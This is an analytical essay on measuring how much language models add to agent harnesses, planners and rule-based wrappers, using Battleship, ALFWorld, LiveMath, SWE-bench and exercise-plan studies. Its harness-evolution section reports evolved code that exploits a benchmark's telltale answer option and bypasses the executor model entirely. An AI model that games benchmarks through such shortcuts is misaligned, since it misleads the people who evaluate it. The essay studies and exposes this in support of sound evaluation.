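A suitable control would be a short script that calls the same optimiser from many starting layouts without a language model. A recent record-breaking run includes one. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 improve a packing program over 14 rounds on a home computer. The run beat the listed records for 10 of its 12 targets by 2.4% to 5.4%, and the model cost $27.72 to use.

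According to the run's log, the starting program, an ordinary optimiser with many starting layouts, had already broken all ten records before the first call to the model. Over all 12 targets, this program raised the total from about 57.39 for the old records to 59.39. The model's changes then raised it to 59.98, which was roughly 23% of the overall improvement.

The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles (5.055) was lower than the record for 101 circles (5.164), so it could not have been optimal. Adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it.

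The model's share could still be larger than it appears from the log. Sander does not say who wrote the starting program, and if a language model did, that work also contributed to the records.

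## A Battleship agent taken apart layer by layer

The log of the packing run happened to record how much of the improvement came before the first call to the model. Jung and Son (2026) designed their experiment to measure this in *How Much LLM Does a Self-Revising Agent Actually Need?*, later retitled *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*. They built a Battleship agent in four layers, only the last of which uses a language model, and tested it after adding each one.

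Many agents instead use a single prompt to cover every job. Deleting one job from such a prompt also changes how the model does the others, so researchers can't trace a drop in the score to a single job. They also can't replace one job, such as reviewing the last shot, with a simple rule, because the model never outputs the review separately. In the layered agent, each job has its own code, with inputs and outputs that researchers can record or replace.

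### The game

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) designed this version of Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* to study how people and language models look for information. An 8×8 grid hides four ships that cover 14 squares. On each turn the player, called the captain, either fires at a square or asks a yes/no question, such as whether any ship lies in row C. A partner who can see the ships answers the questions. The captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and wins by hitting all 14 ship squares. In the noisy version that Jung and Son used, each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong.

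Besides wins, the researchers report F1, which here combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found:

F1 = 2 × hits / (shots + 14)

A small difference in F1 can separate a win from a loss. A captain who wins with the fortieth shot scores 28/54 = 0.519, while one who uses all 40 shots and leaves one ship square unhit scores 26/54 = 0.481.

### The four layers

1. The *tracker* keeps 500 possible arrangements of the ships that fit the results so far. It fires at the square most likely to contain a ship and asks no questions.
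2. The *planner* uses the same tracker but can also ask about regions of the board. It simulates the possible shots and questions before choosing one, and it has limits on how many questions it may ask at different stages.
3. The *rule-based corrector* compares the planner's predictions with what happened. If the predictions have been poor for a while, it changes the planner's settings.
4. The *model-based corrector* works the same way, except that a language model chooses the change.

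Wrong answers make tracking harder, because the captain can't simply discard every arrangement that contradicts an answer. Grand and colleagues multiply an arrangement's weight by 0.9 if it agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it does not. If arrangements with a ship in row C hold 20% of the weight, a "yes" raises their share to:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

The correctors decide when to act by calculating a confidence score from two running averages of the agent's recent errors:

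confidence = 1 − (prediction error + calibration error) / 2

Errors of 0.3 and 0.4, for example, give a confidence of 0.65, which is below the default threshold of 0.72. The rule-based corrector acts only if confidence has been low for at least two turns, three turns have passed since the last correction, and a simulation predicts an improvement. It then applies one of three prepared changes. One, judging by its name, makes the agent concentrate on finishing off a cluster of hits.

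### Results over 54 games

Jung and Son ran every version on 18 boards, three times each.

| Version | Wins | Win rate | F1 | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 27 | 50.0% | 0.522 | 0 |
| Planner | 40 | 74.1% | 0.539 | 11.9 |
| Rule-based corrector, switched off | 31 | 57.4% | 0.552 | 8.0 |
| Rule-based corrector, switched on | 30 | 55.6% | 0.551 | 8.0 |
| Model-based corrector | 29 | 53.7% | 0.557 | 8.9 |

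The planner won 13 more games than the tracker without calling a language model. F1 rose by only 0.017, which Jung and Son attribute to questions mostly turning narrow losses into wins. This is plausible, since turning 13 one-square losses into last-shot wins would raise average F1 by about 0.009, roughly half of the observed rise.

Most of the drop from 40 wins in the table occurred even with the corrector switched off, so neither correction in general nor the language model in particular explains most of it. When Jung and Son added the correction layer, they also changed the rules for when to ask questions, and the agent asked four fewer per game. They list this among the paper's limitations and say that a cleaner test would keep the question rules fixed. The language model's 29 wins should be compared with the 31 that the same agent won without corrections.

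Battleship also suits this kind of code, and the paper tests no other task. Jung and Son accept that the planner's gain may overstate what planning code can do where searching over probabilities is less natural. Some evidence that code can help elsewhere comes from a simulated cyber-defence task. *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy* (Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues, 2026) reports that, compared with giving the models raw observations, using ordinary code to track the state of a network cut the agents' penalties by 52% to 76% with four of six language models. The code did not replace the models, which still chose every action.

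### Intervals that overlap and a difference that is probably real

The 95% confidence intervals for the tracker (37.1% to 62.9%) and the planner (61.1% to 83.9%) overlap slightly, although Jung and Son's paper calls them non-overlapping. This mistake doesn't undo the result, because two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, according to *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers.

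A direct test starts by assuming that both versions have the same true win rate, estimated from their combined 67 wins in 108 games as 62%:

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 × 2/54) ≈ 0.093

z = (0.741 − 0.500) / 0.093 ≈ 2.6

A difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The overlap check is stricter because it adds the two margins of error together, as if both results had to be off by the maximum in opposite directions. These intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of about 26 points, while the direct test requires about 18.

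Comparing several versions makes it more likely that some pair will look different by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference 19% of the time when testing all six pairs without a correction. Jung and Son name three key comparisons. Dividing the usual 5% cutoff by three gives 1.7%, which the planner's result meets. Correcting for all six pairs of layers would lower the cutoff to 0.8%, and the result would be borderline.

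A paired test, like the one on the shop's tickets, would be better because both versions played the same boards. Its result could vary widely, though, because the totals don't show which games each version won. If the planner won every game that the tracker won, the games that only one version won split 13–0. If the versions are equally good, a split at least that uneven has a chance of about 1 in 4,000. If they disagreed as often as the totals allow, the split is 27–14, and the chance is about 6%.

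Even that treats the 54 games as independent, although each board appears three times. Miller warns that repeated attempts at the same question are not separate evidence and recommends averaging them first. *DreamBench-SWE (2026)*, a test of software agents with three runs per task, keeps the runs of each task together in a paired permutation test. For Battleship, such a test would take the difference in wins on each board, randomly flip the signs of these differences many times, and count how often the total came out at 13 or more in either direction. That would happen about once in 4,000 trials if the planner gained one win on each of 13 boards, but 6% of the time if it gained three on each of four boards and one on a fifth. The planner probably beats the tracker, but judging the strength of the evidence would require the board-by-board results.

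### What the language model did in its slot

The language model chose a correction on 101 turns, or 4.3% of the total, which is about two calls per game. Jung and Son set the confidence threshold and measured the resulting call rate. In a preliminary run of 18 games, a threshold of 0.5 produced no calls, 0.72 produced calls on 1.1% of turns, and 1.0 produced calls on 4.6%. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so raising the threshold further would not produce more calls. To use the model more, the researchers would have to relax one of the other conditions.

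Calling the model rarely keeps its cost down, but doesn't show that it matters little. In one game, the rule-based corrector acted on only three turns and the agent won with an F1 of 0.609. Without corrections, the agent fired all 40 shots, found nine of the 14 squares and lost.

Two fewer wins out of 54 is also weak evidence about the model's effect. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change in win rate runs from a loss of about 22 percentage points to a gain of about 15. In the preliminary run, the agent won more games with the model active (11 of 18) than with it inactive (9). Jung and Son acknowledge that 54 games are too few for tight intervals.

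They are more confident about the rule-based corrector, which raised F1 by up to 0.140 on some boards and lowered it by up to 0.148 on others. They conclude that the mechanism works but acts at the wrong times on some boards. However, each board's figure averages only three games. On the board with the rescued game, the average gain was 0.092, and that single game accounts for all of it:

(0.609 − 0.333) / 3 = 0.092

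Any correction changes the shots that follow, so even a useless corrector would help in some games and hurt in others. Running each board with many more seeds would show whether the corrector consistently helps on the same boards.

The experiment found no clear benefit from this model in this role, and it doesn't support a broader conclusion. The model was small, with 9 billion parameters, and ran locally. It could change the planner's settings but did not choose the shots or questions. The model-based corrector also used a threshold of 1.0, while the rules default to 0.72. Running the rules at 1.0 would separate the effect of which correction is chosen from the effect of when it is made, and a corrector that picked changes at random would provide a null component. Putting a stronger model in the same role would test whether the weakness lay in the model or in the role.

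*ReForge (2026)* tests a model in a similar position more cleanly. Its language model revises the rules that a video-streaming program uses to choose picture quality. The researchers replaced the model with three revisers that use no language model and had no more data than it did. The language model scored 1.794 on average, and the best replacement, an evolutionary search, scored 1.771. The gap is small, but the worst of the three runs with the language model beat the best run of any replacement. The search also had a computing advantage, because it could try out up to 64 candidates per round in each test case, while the model tried out none.

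### Language models that play the whole game

Jung and Son also let language models play without any of the layers, choosing every shot and question themselves. GPT-5-mini won 77.8% of its games, about the same as the planner's 74.1%. The smaller GPT-5-nano won 29.6%, and Llama-4-Scout, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, won none. So a language model can play this game well, but the planning code does about as well as GPT-5-mini and is much cheaper to run because it makes no model calls.

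The earlier study by Grand and colleagues reports results for language models combined with this kind of code. In the right-hand column below, the model still decides when to ask and suggests questions, while the code picks the most informative one and aims the shots.

| Model | F1 alone | F1 with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.722 |

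GPT-5 leads Llama-4-Scout by 0.349 when the models work alone but trails by 0.019 when both have the code. The code does for the weaker models what GPT-5 can already do, so the combined scores are almost useless for judging which model is better. This resembles masking, although the code here chooses good moves rather than blocking bad ones.

In the earlier study, adding code that also decides when to ask raised Llama-4-Scout to 0.764, well above the 0.557 that Jung and Son's agent reached. They treat the comparison as a rough guide because they used their own boards and tracker. Part of the gap is present even without questions or language models, since a captain that only tracks probabilities and shoots scored 0.614 in the earlier study, about the same as human players, and 0.522 in theirs. If their tracker is weaker, it also left more room for the planner's questions to help. The first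 version of their paper quotes an 82% win rate from the earlier study, but that figure is from simulated head-to-head matches against human players, not the share of games finished.

Jung and Son suggest that their agent may also lack good questions. Its code can only ask about regions, while a language model can ask about anything, such as whether the longest ship is vertical. In the earlier study, adding a model's questions to a captain that already aimed by probability raised F1 from 0.614 to about 0.75. That comparison had no control in which ordinary code generated equally varied questions.

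Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024), in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, had included such a control in a simpler task, asking one good question about a partly revealed 6×6 board. They compared language models with a hand-written grammar that assembles questions at random from terms such as ship colour, size and location. They scored each question by how much its answer was expected to narrow down the possible boards, in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities. Single questions from GPT-4 averaged 0.77 bits, and those from the grammar averaged 0.36. When code chose the best of five suggestions, the language models and the grammar performed about equally well. Nobody has yet tested that grammar in the full game, which would show how much of the gain from asking questions depends on a language model.

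## Agent programs that improved until they stopped calling the model

Jung and Son wrote their Battleship agent's code by hand and then measured how much the language model added to it. Researchers now also use AI to write such code. In *harness evolution*, a strong model repeatedly rewrites the code and prompts around a fixed model, tests each version on a set of tasks and keeps the one that scores best. The winning program does not have to call the fixed model, and in two recent runs it did not.

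### How the code gets rewritten

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a system that works in a loop:

1. The fixed model, called the *executor*, attempts a set of tasks, the *search set*, with the current harness.
2. The system saves the harness code, the scores and a full record of each attempt in a folder.
3. A coding agent, called the *proposer*, reads the folder, looks for reasons why attempts failed and writes new versions of the harness.
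4. The system tests the new versions on the same tasks, saves the results and starts again.

A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. Each harness is an ordinary Python program, so the proposer can change anything from the wording of a prompt to the whole decision procedure. Lee and colleagues expected coding models to favour "coherent algorithms rather than brittle, hard-coded solutions". They added that overfitting is easier to see in code than in a network's weights.

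### A household agent with no model calls

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran this system on ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores. A typical goal is to heat some food and put it on a table. The agent reads short descriptions of what it can see and chooses commands such as opening the fridge or picking up a mug. It succeeds if it reaches the goal within 50 steps.

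The executor was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, and the proposer was the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. With the original 66-line harness, the small model solved none of the 50 search games. The evolved 503-line harness solved all 50 without calling the model. The same thing happened with a 2-billion-parameter executor.

The new code plays the game by fixed rules. It matches the goal against a few sentence patterns to find out which object to move, where to put it and whether to heat, cool or clean it first. A lookup table lists the likely places for each of 47 kinds of object. For example, the program looks for a tomato on the countertop and the dining table. It always heats objects in the microwave, cools them in the fridge and cleans them in the sink. It also keeps track of what it has seen and breaks out of repeated actions.

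It isn't surprising that rules work here. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) generated the goals in *ALFWorld* from two sentence templates for each of six task types. They also wrote a rule-based player, which splits a task into steps such as finding the object, finding the microwave and heating the object, and they called designing one "relatively straightforward". This benchmark therefore had a deterministic baseline before any of the models in the experiment existed.

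### Dividing a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues developed a method, Harness-Delta Attribution, to find out where the gains from harness evolution come from. It adds two controls to the usual comparison of the original and evolved harnesses. One is the original harness with as much computing per task as the evolved one uses, for example through repeated attempts. The other is the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled. With S as the score on the search set, the three parts are:

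T = S(original, matched compute) − S(original)

O = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts disabled)

G = S(evolved, shortcuts disabled) − S(original, matched compute)

The total gain, S(evolved) − S(original), is T + O + G, where T is the gain that extra computing alone would give, O is the gain that depends on the detected shortcuts, and G is the rest. For the household controller, T is zero because the new program uses less computing than the old one. Disabling the new program's tables and recipes removes the whole gain, so O is 100% of it and G is zero.

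In one mixed result, evolution raised the score of the model Qwen3-4B by 13 tasks, or 27.1 percentage points, on a sample of 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

The evolved harness warned the model whenever a fix added 12 or more lines, deleted 8 or more, or repeated itself. The proposer had based these limits on which attempts succeeded on the search set, so they might discourage a correct longer fix on other tasks. With this rule disabled, the harness solved three fewer tasks. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original. To match that, Ding and colleagues gave the original three attempts at each task instead of two, and it solved three more tasks.

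O = 3/48 ≈ 6.3 points, or 23% of the gain

T = 3/48 ≈ 6.3 points, or 23% of the gain

G = (13 − 3 − 3)/48 ≈ 14.6 points, or 54% of the gain

A more general improvement probably helped with the seven remaining tasks. The evolved harness alerts the model when a command fails to change a file, which should be useful in any software repair.

The percentages are less precise than they look because O and T each depend on a net difference of three tasks. The significance test covers the total gain but not its parts.

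### Results for four benchmarks

The study covers 25 settings, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of three evolution systems. The gain was statistically significant in 21 of them. Across those 21, O averaged 54% of the gain and T averaged 14%. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21.

These averages combine very different benchmarks. Averaging the published results for each one separately, and rounding, gives:

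| Benchmark | Settings | O | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath, multiple-choice mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE, lists of creative answers | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Almost all of the detected overfitting comes from ALFWorld and LiveMath, which supply 13 of the 21 settings. If each benchmark counted equally, O would average 44% and T 22%. The 54% therefore depends on the selection of tests, and would have been much lower with more software tasks.

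All three evolution systems found a flaw in LiveMath. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and that option is the right answer all 21 times. A harness evolved by one system searched for this wording and returned the matching option without calling the model. The other two systems added this pattern to the model's instructions.

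On CREATE, which rewards long and varied lists of answers, the evolved harnesses mostly called the model more often. One made 20 calls per question. For one of the three models, the original harness did better than the evolved one when given the same computing budget.

T matches only the computing that the finished harness uses, so it still leaves out the computing used in the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included the search by comparing five rounds of evolution with five attempts per task on 89 command-line tasks. The models had no access to the tests that decide whether a solution is correct. Across three models, the average score was 68.2% with the original harness, 67.4% with the evolved one, and 72.3% when the model chose the best of its own five attempts. Evolution was more useful in the long games with unfamiliar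 rules in ARC-AGI-3, where revising the harness for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80%.

### Why O is a minimum and G a maximum

An AI agent does most of the attribution by following written instructions, and a human reviewer checks two of its decisions. The first is how to match the computing budgets, including whether to count calls or tokens and how to combine several attempts. The second is which mechanisms to disable, where the reviewer checks the evidence that each one is a shortcut and the edit that disables it.

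The reviewing agent can miss a shortcut, or find one that it cannot remove without also removing useful code. Either way, the shortcut stays in the program and its effect counts towards G. Ding and colleagues therefore treat O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on improvement that would carry over to other tasks. This is right only if everything the reviewing agent disables is a shortcut. For example, the recipe for heating food in a microwave may be ordinary knowledge, since microwaves heat food in most kitchens. If so, counting it as overfitting makes O too high.

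G also includes the effect of luck. Evolution keeps the best of many versions on a small set of tasks, and the best score is usually due partly to chance. Neither control removes this effect. In two of the software settings, both with a G of 100%, the gain was only four or five tasks out of 48. Even if evolution had broken no task that the original solved, neither gain would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test, although both were under the researchers' own test.

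The tests on new tasks confirm that a high G does not guarantee a better harness. Two of the five software harnesses had a G of 100% but did worse than the originals on 50 held-out bugs. Outside ALFWorld, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than on the search set in 13 of 15 settings and less than half as large in eight. Choosing the harness by its score on a separate validation set improved the held-out result in 10 of 16 settings and worsened it in six.

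Held-out tests can also miss a shortcut that works throughout a benchmark. The LiveMath option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is always correct there too. With its evolved harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B got all 53 of these right but only 22 of the other 71, so its overall score of 60% is weak evidence of mathematical ability.

The household controller also did well on new games, solving 112 of 120 (93.3%). Of the 120 games, 75 belonged to three task types absent from the search set, such as cooling an object. The controller failed only eight games in all, so it solved at least 67 of these 75.

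The program contains a recipe for cooling, although no search game required cooling. The proposer received an overall score on 36 validation games that included cooling tasks, but it had no access to the games themselves. Ding and colleagues suggest that the stronger model wrote prior knowledge of this well-known benchmark into the code.

### Is a program without a model a legitimate solution?

Overfitting usually means doing well on familiar examples and badly on new ones, so a program that solves 93% of new games is hard to call overfitted. It also costs almost nothing to run, and people can read it. If someone needed an agent for exactly this simulator, these 503 lines of Python would be a good replacement for a language model that solved no games.

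In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a separate Python player for each of 16 one-player text games that would make no model calls during play. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for the much larger GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting and 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the lower average, GPT-5.2 did better than the programs on five games and worse on three, with eight ties. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests, with and without extended reasoning, cost about $640.

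The same team also tried letting the model choose moves, with code that only rejected illegal ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash then averaged 0.745, up from 0.673 without the code but well below the programs that did not call it. This isn't a clean ablation, because the researchers optimised the full programs for reward and the move checker only for legality, but it does show that removing the model can be a sensible design choice.

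The objection is therefore a sound defence of the program, but it doesn't support the claim that the small model improved. The finished ALFWorld program never calls the model, so the model adds nothing to the score. No experiment is needed to establish this, because replacing the model with anything, even a component that outputs nothing, would leave the score at 100%. A leaderboard entry that credited Qwen3.5-0.8B with 100% on ALFWorld would be wrong.

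Claude Opus 4.8 deserves some of the credit because it wrote the code. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how a strong model's abilities can transfer through the code it writes. In the study, strong models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91, largely by moving reasoning into fixed code and treating each benchmark differently. The paper proposes using a harness's quality to measure the model that built it. For ALFWorld, a useful control would be to ask Opus for a rule-based player directly, without any rounds of evolution. If that player worked as well, the search would also have added little.

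The program's value also depends on where it will be used. Shridhar and colleagues collected goals that people wrote in their own words, including 66 verbs and 189 nouns absent from the templates. A program that looks for the word "cool" could fail when someone asks it to "chill" an apple. Running the controller on these goals would test whether its rules work beyond the templates, and would give the language model a useful task.

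### Counting the calls

A log of model calls would have exposed the ALFWorld case immediately. The test program only has to count the harness's calls to the executor and report the total beside the score. A score of 100% with zero calls is enough to show that the model played no part.

Limits on cost would not catch it. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, try to prevent overfitting during the search. They track how many tokens the executor uses and accept a more expensive harness only if its gain justifies the increase:

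relative increase in cost ≤ fixed allowance + rate × gain in score

A program that stops calling the model cuts the cost by 100%, so it easily passes the cost check. The system also has a language model read each proposed change before testing and reject logic specific to the benchmark. This review is more likely to reject a table of household objects. Harnesses evolved this way gained 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.3 on a set of engineering problems, neither of which the search had used.

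The log should record the number of model calls for each task, because an average can hide tasks with no calls. The LiveMath harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B skipped the model on the 21 questions with the telltale option but called it several times on each of the others. Its average number of calls could therefore be higher than the original harness's, even though the model had no part in 60% of the answers.

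A call to the model also does not show that its answer mattered. In another LiveMath run, the prompt told Claude Opus 4.8 when to choose the telltale option, so the log would show normal use of the model. Researchers would have to score the questions with and without that option separately, or remove the instruction, to detect this. If a harness calls the model but discards its answer, the call count also looks normal, and only replacing the model with a null component would reveal the problem.

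## Exercise plans written by a language model and corrected by rules

Code that corrects a model's answers can also hide how good they were, an effect called masking in the first section. The effect is easy to see in FITTER, a system that writes exercise plans for people who have had cancer or a stroke, because its developers also scored the plans with the correcting code switched off.

### How FITTER writes and corrects a plan

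Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription*, tested FITTER on the records of 400 volunteers in All of Us, a US health research programme. Of these, 300 had a cancer diagnosis and 100 had had a stroke. The records contain diagnoses, medications, survey answers and activity tracker data. When FITTER needs a language model to produce a plan, it uses Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that runs inside the programme's secure computing system.

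The system works in four steps:

1. Fixed rules search the record for risks, such as a history of falls or a drug that can damage the heart. The language model then reviews the record for risks that the rules missed. It can add risks but cannot remove any.
2. A fixed table turns each risk into constraints on the plan. A risk of falling, for example, rules out activities in which people often fall, and some other risks cap effort at 6 on a ten-point scale.
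3. The model drafts the plan in stages: types of exercise, sessions per week, effort and session length, weekly total, and progression over 12 weeks. At each stage it sees the constraints, its earlier choices and up to eight passages that a search program retrieves from four published guidance documents.
4. A deterministic audit checks the draft against the constraints. Where the draft breaks one, the audit corrects the plan and recalculates whatever depends on the correction. If it shortens a session, for instance, it also lowers the weekly total. It repeats this until it finds no more violations or has no further correction to make.

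A different language model, from the GPT-5 family, then checked each finished plan for constraint violations. It found none in 394 of FITTER's 400 plans (98.5%). Five other ways of prompting Qwen3.5-9B, without FITTER's machinery, scored between 75.8% and 85.8%.

### Three drops that do not add up

Li and colleagues removed one part of FITTER at a time and ran each version on the 300 cancer patients.

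| Version | Plans with no detected violation | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.0% | |
| Without guideline retrieval | 82.0% | 17.0 |
| Without the model's safety review | 76.3% | 22.7 |
| Without the audit | 62.0% | 37.0 |

The audit makes the largest difference when the other parts are present. But the drops from removing each part can't be added up to credit the audit with 37.0 of 76.7 points, or about half of the system's safety. If the drops were separate shares, removing all three parts would leave a score of 22.3%. The simplest rival, a single prompt to the same model, has none of the three parts and scored 75.8% on the full set of 400 people. FITTER's lead over that prompt is 22.8 points, less than a third of 76.7.

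The drops overlap because the parts depend on one another. The model's safety review supplies some of the constraints that the audit enforces, so removing the review also leaves the audit with fewer constraints to enforce. If a plan needs several parts in order to pass, it counts towards the drop for each one.

### The masking formula

The audit acts only on a complete draft, so the version without the audit shows the drafts before correction. The model broke at least one constraint in 38% of its drafts, even though it was given the constraints. After the audit, 1% of the plans had a detected violation.

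A short formula describes what such a wrapper does to a score. Suppose a draft is safe with probability p, and the wrapper leaves safe drafts alone. It catches a share c of the unsafe drafts, and its replacement for a caught draft is safe with probability f. Then

final safety rate = p + (1 − p)cf

For two drafters with different values of p, subtracting one rate from the other gives

difference after the wrapper = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − cf)

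The wrapper therefore shrinks the gap between the drafters by the factor 1 − cf. With cf = 0.95, a good drafter at 0.9 and a poor one at 0.2 end up close together:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96

The wrapper shrinks a gap of 70 percentage points to 3.5 and makes smaller gaps very hard to detect. A researcher needs about 200 drafts from each drafter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.9 and 0.8 at the usual 5% significance level. After the wrapper, those rates become 0.995 and 0.990, and the same test needs about 4,700 plans from each.

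For FITTER, 0.62 + 0.38cf = 0.99, so cf is about 0.97. If the audit worked equally well on every drafter's plans, improving the drafts by ten points would raise the final score by about a quarter of a point, or less than one plan in 300.

FITTER's own results contradict that assumption. Without guideline retrieval but with the audit still running, 82.0% of plans passed. An audit with cf = 0.97 would have raised the score to 97% even if every draft had been unsafe, so this audit must have repaired at most 82% of the unsafe drafts. The drafts presumably had faults that the judge recognised but the audit could not detect or correct. The formula gives a useful first estimate, but c and f can change with the drafter, and measuring that change requires running another drafter through the same wrapper.

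The formula also assumes that the wrapper never spoils a good draft. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, drop this assumption in a study of language models that check and revise their own answers to financial questions. If a revision spoils a share d of what was right, the final rate becomes

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)cf

and revising helps only if the share of errors, 1 − p, is greater than d/(cf + d). Guo and colleagues count the individual facts that a complete answer needs. Asking a model to check its answer and revise it recovered 8.1% of the facts it had missed and damaged 6.7% of those it had right. At these average rates, revision pays only when more than 45% of the facts are missing or wrong:

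0.067 / (0.081 + 0.067) ≈ 0.45

Their own method first estimates whether a draft needs repair and then restricts what the model may change. It recovered 14.6% of faulty drafts and damaged 2.1% of correct ones, which lowers the threshold to about 13%. Neither method hides much of the gap between two drafters. Revision multiplies that gap by 1 − cf − d, which is about 0.85 for the simple revision and 0.83 for the restricted one, compared with 0.03 for FITTER's audit.

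### What FITTER's safety score cannot show

Li and colleagues never replaced the drafting model with something simpler. All versions of FITTER and all five comparison systems use Qwen3.5-9B. The obvious non-AI control is a fixed template, such as ten minutes of easy walking three times a week with standard advice on when to stop. It would stay within most people's limits on effort and duration, and the audit could change it for everyone else. The template might well score close to 99%, so FITTER's score is not evidence that a language model is needed to write the plans.

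The test also favours the audit because the judge's checklist contains the same constraints that the audit enforces. The judge was given the plan and the checklist but not the patient's record, so it couldn't flag a danger that wasn't on the checklist. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the 98.5% as agreement with a specification drawn from the record, not as an estimate of clinical safety. The five competing systems were given the patient's profile but apparently not the constraints, so the judge may have marked them on rules they weren't given.

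Despite that disadvantage, the simplest rival wrote safer drafts than FITTER did. Of its 400 plans, 303 passed. Even if all 100 of its stroke plans passed, at least 203 of its 300 cancer plans must have passed too. That is 67.7%, compared with 62.0% for FITTER's uncorrected drafts. FITTER's drafts may have scored lower because its plans contain more exact doses, which give a judge more to find fault with. The finished score of 99.0% doesn't show this difference in the drafts.

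Running the simplest rival's plans through FITTER's audit would complete the two-by-two design from the first section. With cf = 0.97, the formula predicts that they would score about 99%. If they did, retrieval and staged drafting would have added nothing to safety beyond what one prompt and the audit achieve. The result without retrieval is a reason to run this test rather than trust the prediction.

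### What clinicians thought of the plans

An exercise plan can satisfy every constraint and still be useless, so Li and colleagues also asked four clinicians to rate 80 of FITTER's finished plans, with one clinician rating each plan. The clinicians would have accepted 37 plans as written and 35 with changes, and they rejected eight. They rated 51 plans as free of safety concerns, 27 as partly so and two as unsafe. The 64% with no concerns is much lower than the judge's 98.5%, partly because clinicians could consider things the constraints did not cover, such as a patient's use of fentanyl around exercise.

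The most common complaints were that a plan left out a recommended kind of exercise or ignored the patient's goals or equipment. In 14 reviews, clinicians said the starting dose did not fit how active the patient already was. One fairly active patient, for example, got a plan that was too easy. A rule that only sets upper limits can't detect a plan that is too easy, and a cautious template would often produce one.

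These ratings are some evidence of whether the finished plans are useful, but they don't show what the model contributed, because the clinicians saw no plans from a rival system, a template or the uncorrected drafts. The automatic measures compare FITTER with other systems, and the results are mixed. On a score for how specific the instructions are, FITTER beat the simplest rival by 0.552 to 0.529, but when the four parts of that score count equally, the rival leads by 0.573 to 0.516. FITTER's plans also resembled the published guidance more closely, but that guidance consists of the same documents that FITTER retrieves from.

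### Scoring drafts and counting repairs

The most direct remedy for masking is *raw-output scoring*, or scoring the model's drafts before the wrapper changes them. In *SafeRun*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) show how much this can reveal. They asked five language models for running plans, first with the safety rules in the prompt and then with a solver that enforces the rules. In the second arrangement, the model translates the runner's request into instructions for the solver, which builds the plan. Another language model scored how well each plan followed the request.

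| Model | Safe: prompt only | Safe: with solver | Follows request: prompt only | Follows request: with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 100% | 85.2 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 100% | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.5% | 100% | 66.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 100% | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.0% | 100% | 58.8 | 82.1 |

The models' safety scores differ by almost 38 points without the solver and not at all with it. The solver also narrows the gap in how well the plans follow requests from 31 points to 9, but GPT-5 still leads. A measure of usefulness can therefore distinguish between models with the same safety score.

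A do-nothing control shows why safety alone is not enough to judge these plans. The rules limit the number of hard sessions, space them out, and cap weekly, daily and high-intensity distance. A plan with seven rest days a week breaks none of these rules and would score 100% for safety, but it would be useless to someone training for a race.

Scoring drafts separately takes time, and some teams can't do it for every test. A quicker option is to report the *intervention rate*, the share of outputs or actions that the wrapper changes or blocks. If c is 0.975 and the wrapper raises no false alarms, it will change about 10% of the drafts from the drafter at 0.9 and 78% of those from the drafter at 0.2, even though their finished plans differ by only 3.5 points.

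FITTER records the original value, the new value and the triggering constraint for every repair, but Li and colleagues do not report an intervention rate. In the ablation, 297 of the 300 cancer plans passed with the audit and 186 passed without it, so the audit must have changed at least 111 plans, or 37%.

Guo and colleagues report much more detail. Their system sent 54.1% of drafts for repair and changed 35.0% of all answers. Of the changed answers, 8.4% lost something that had been correct. These figures help readers distinguish a system that rarely needs repair from one that makes many changes and happens to improve the answers overall.

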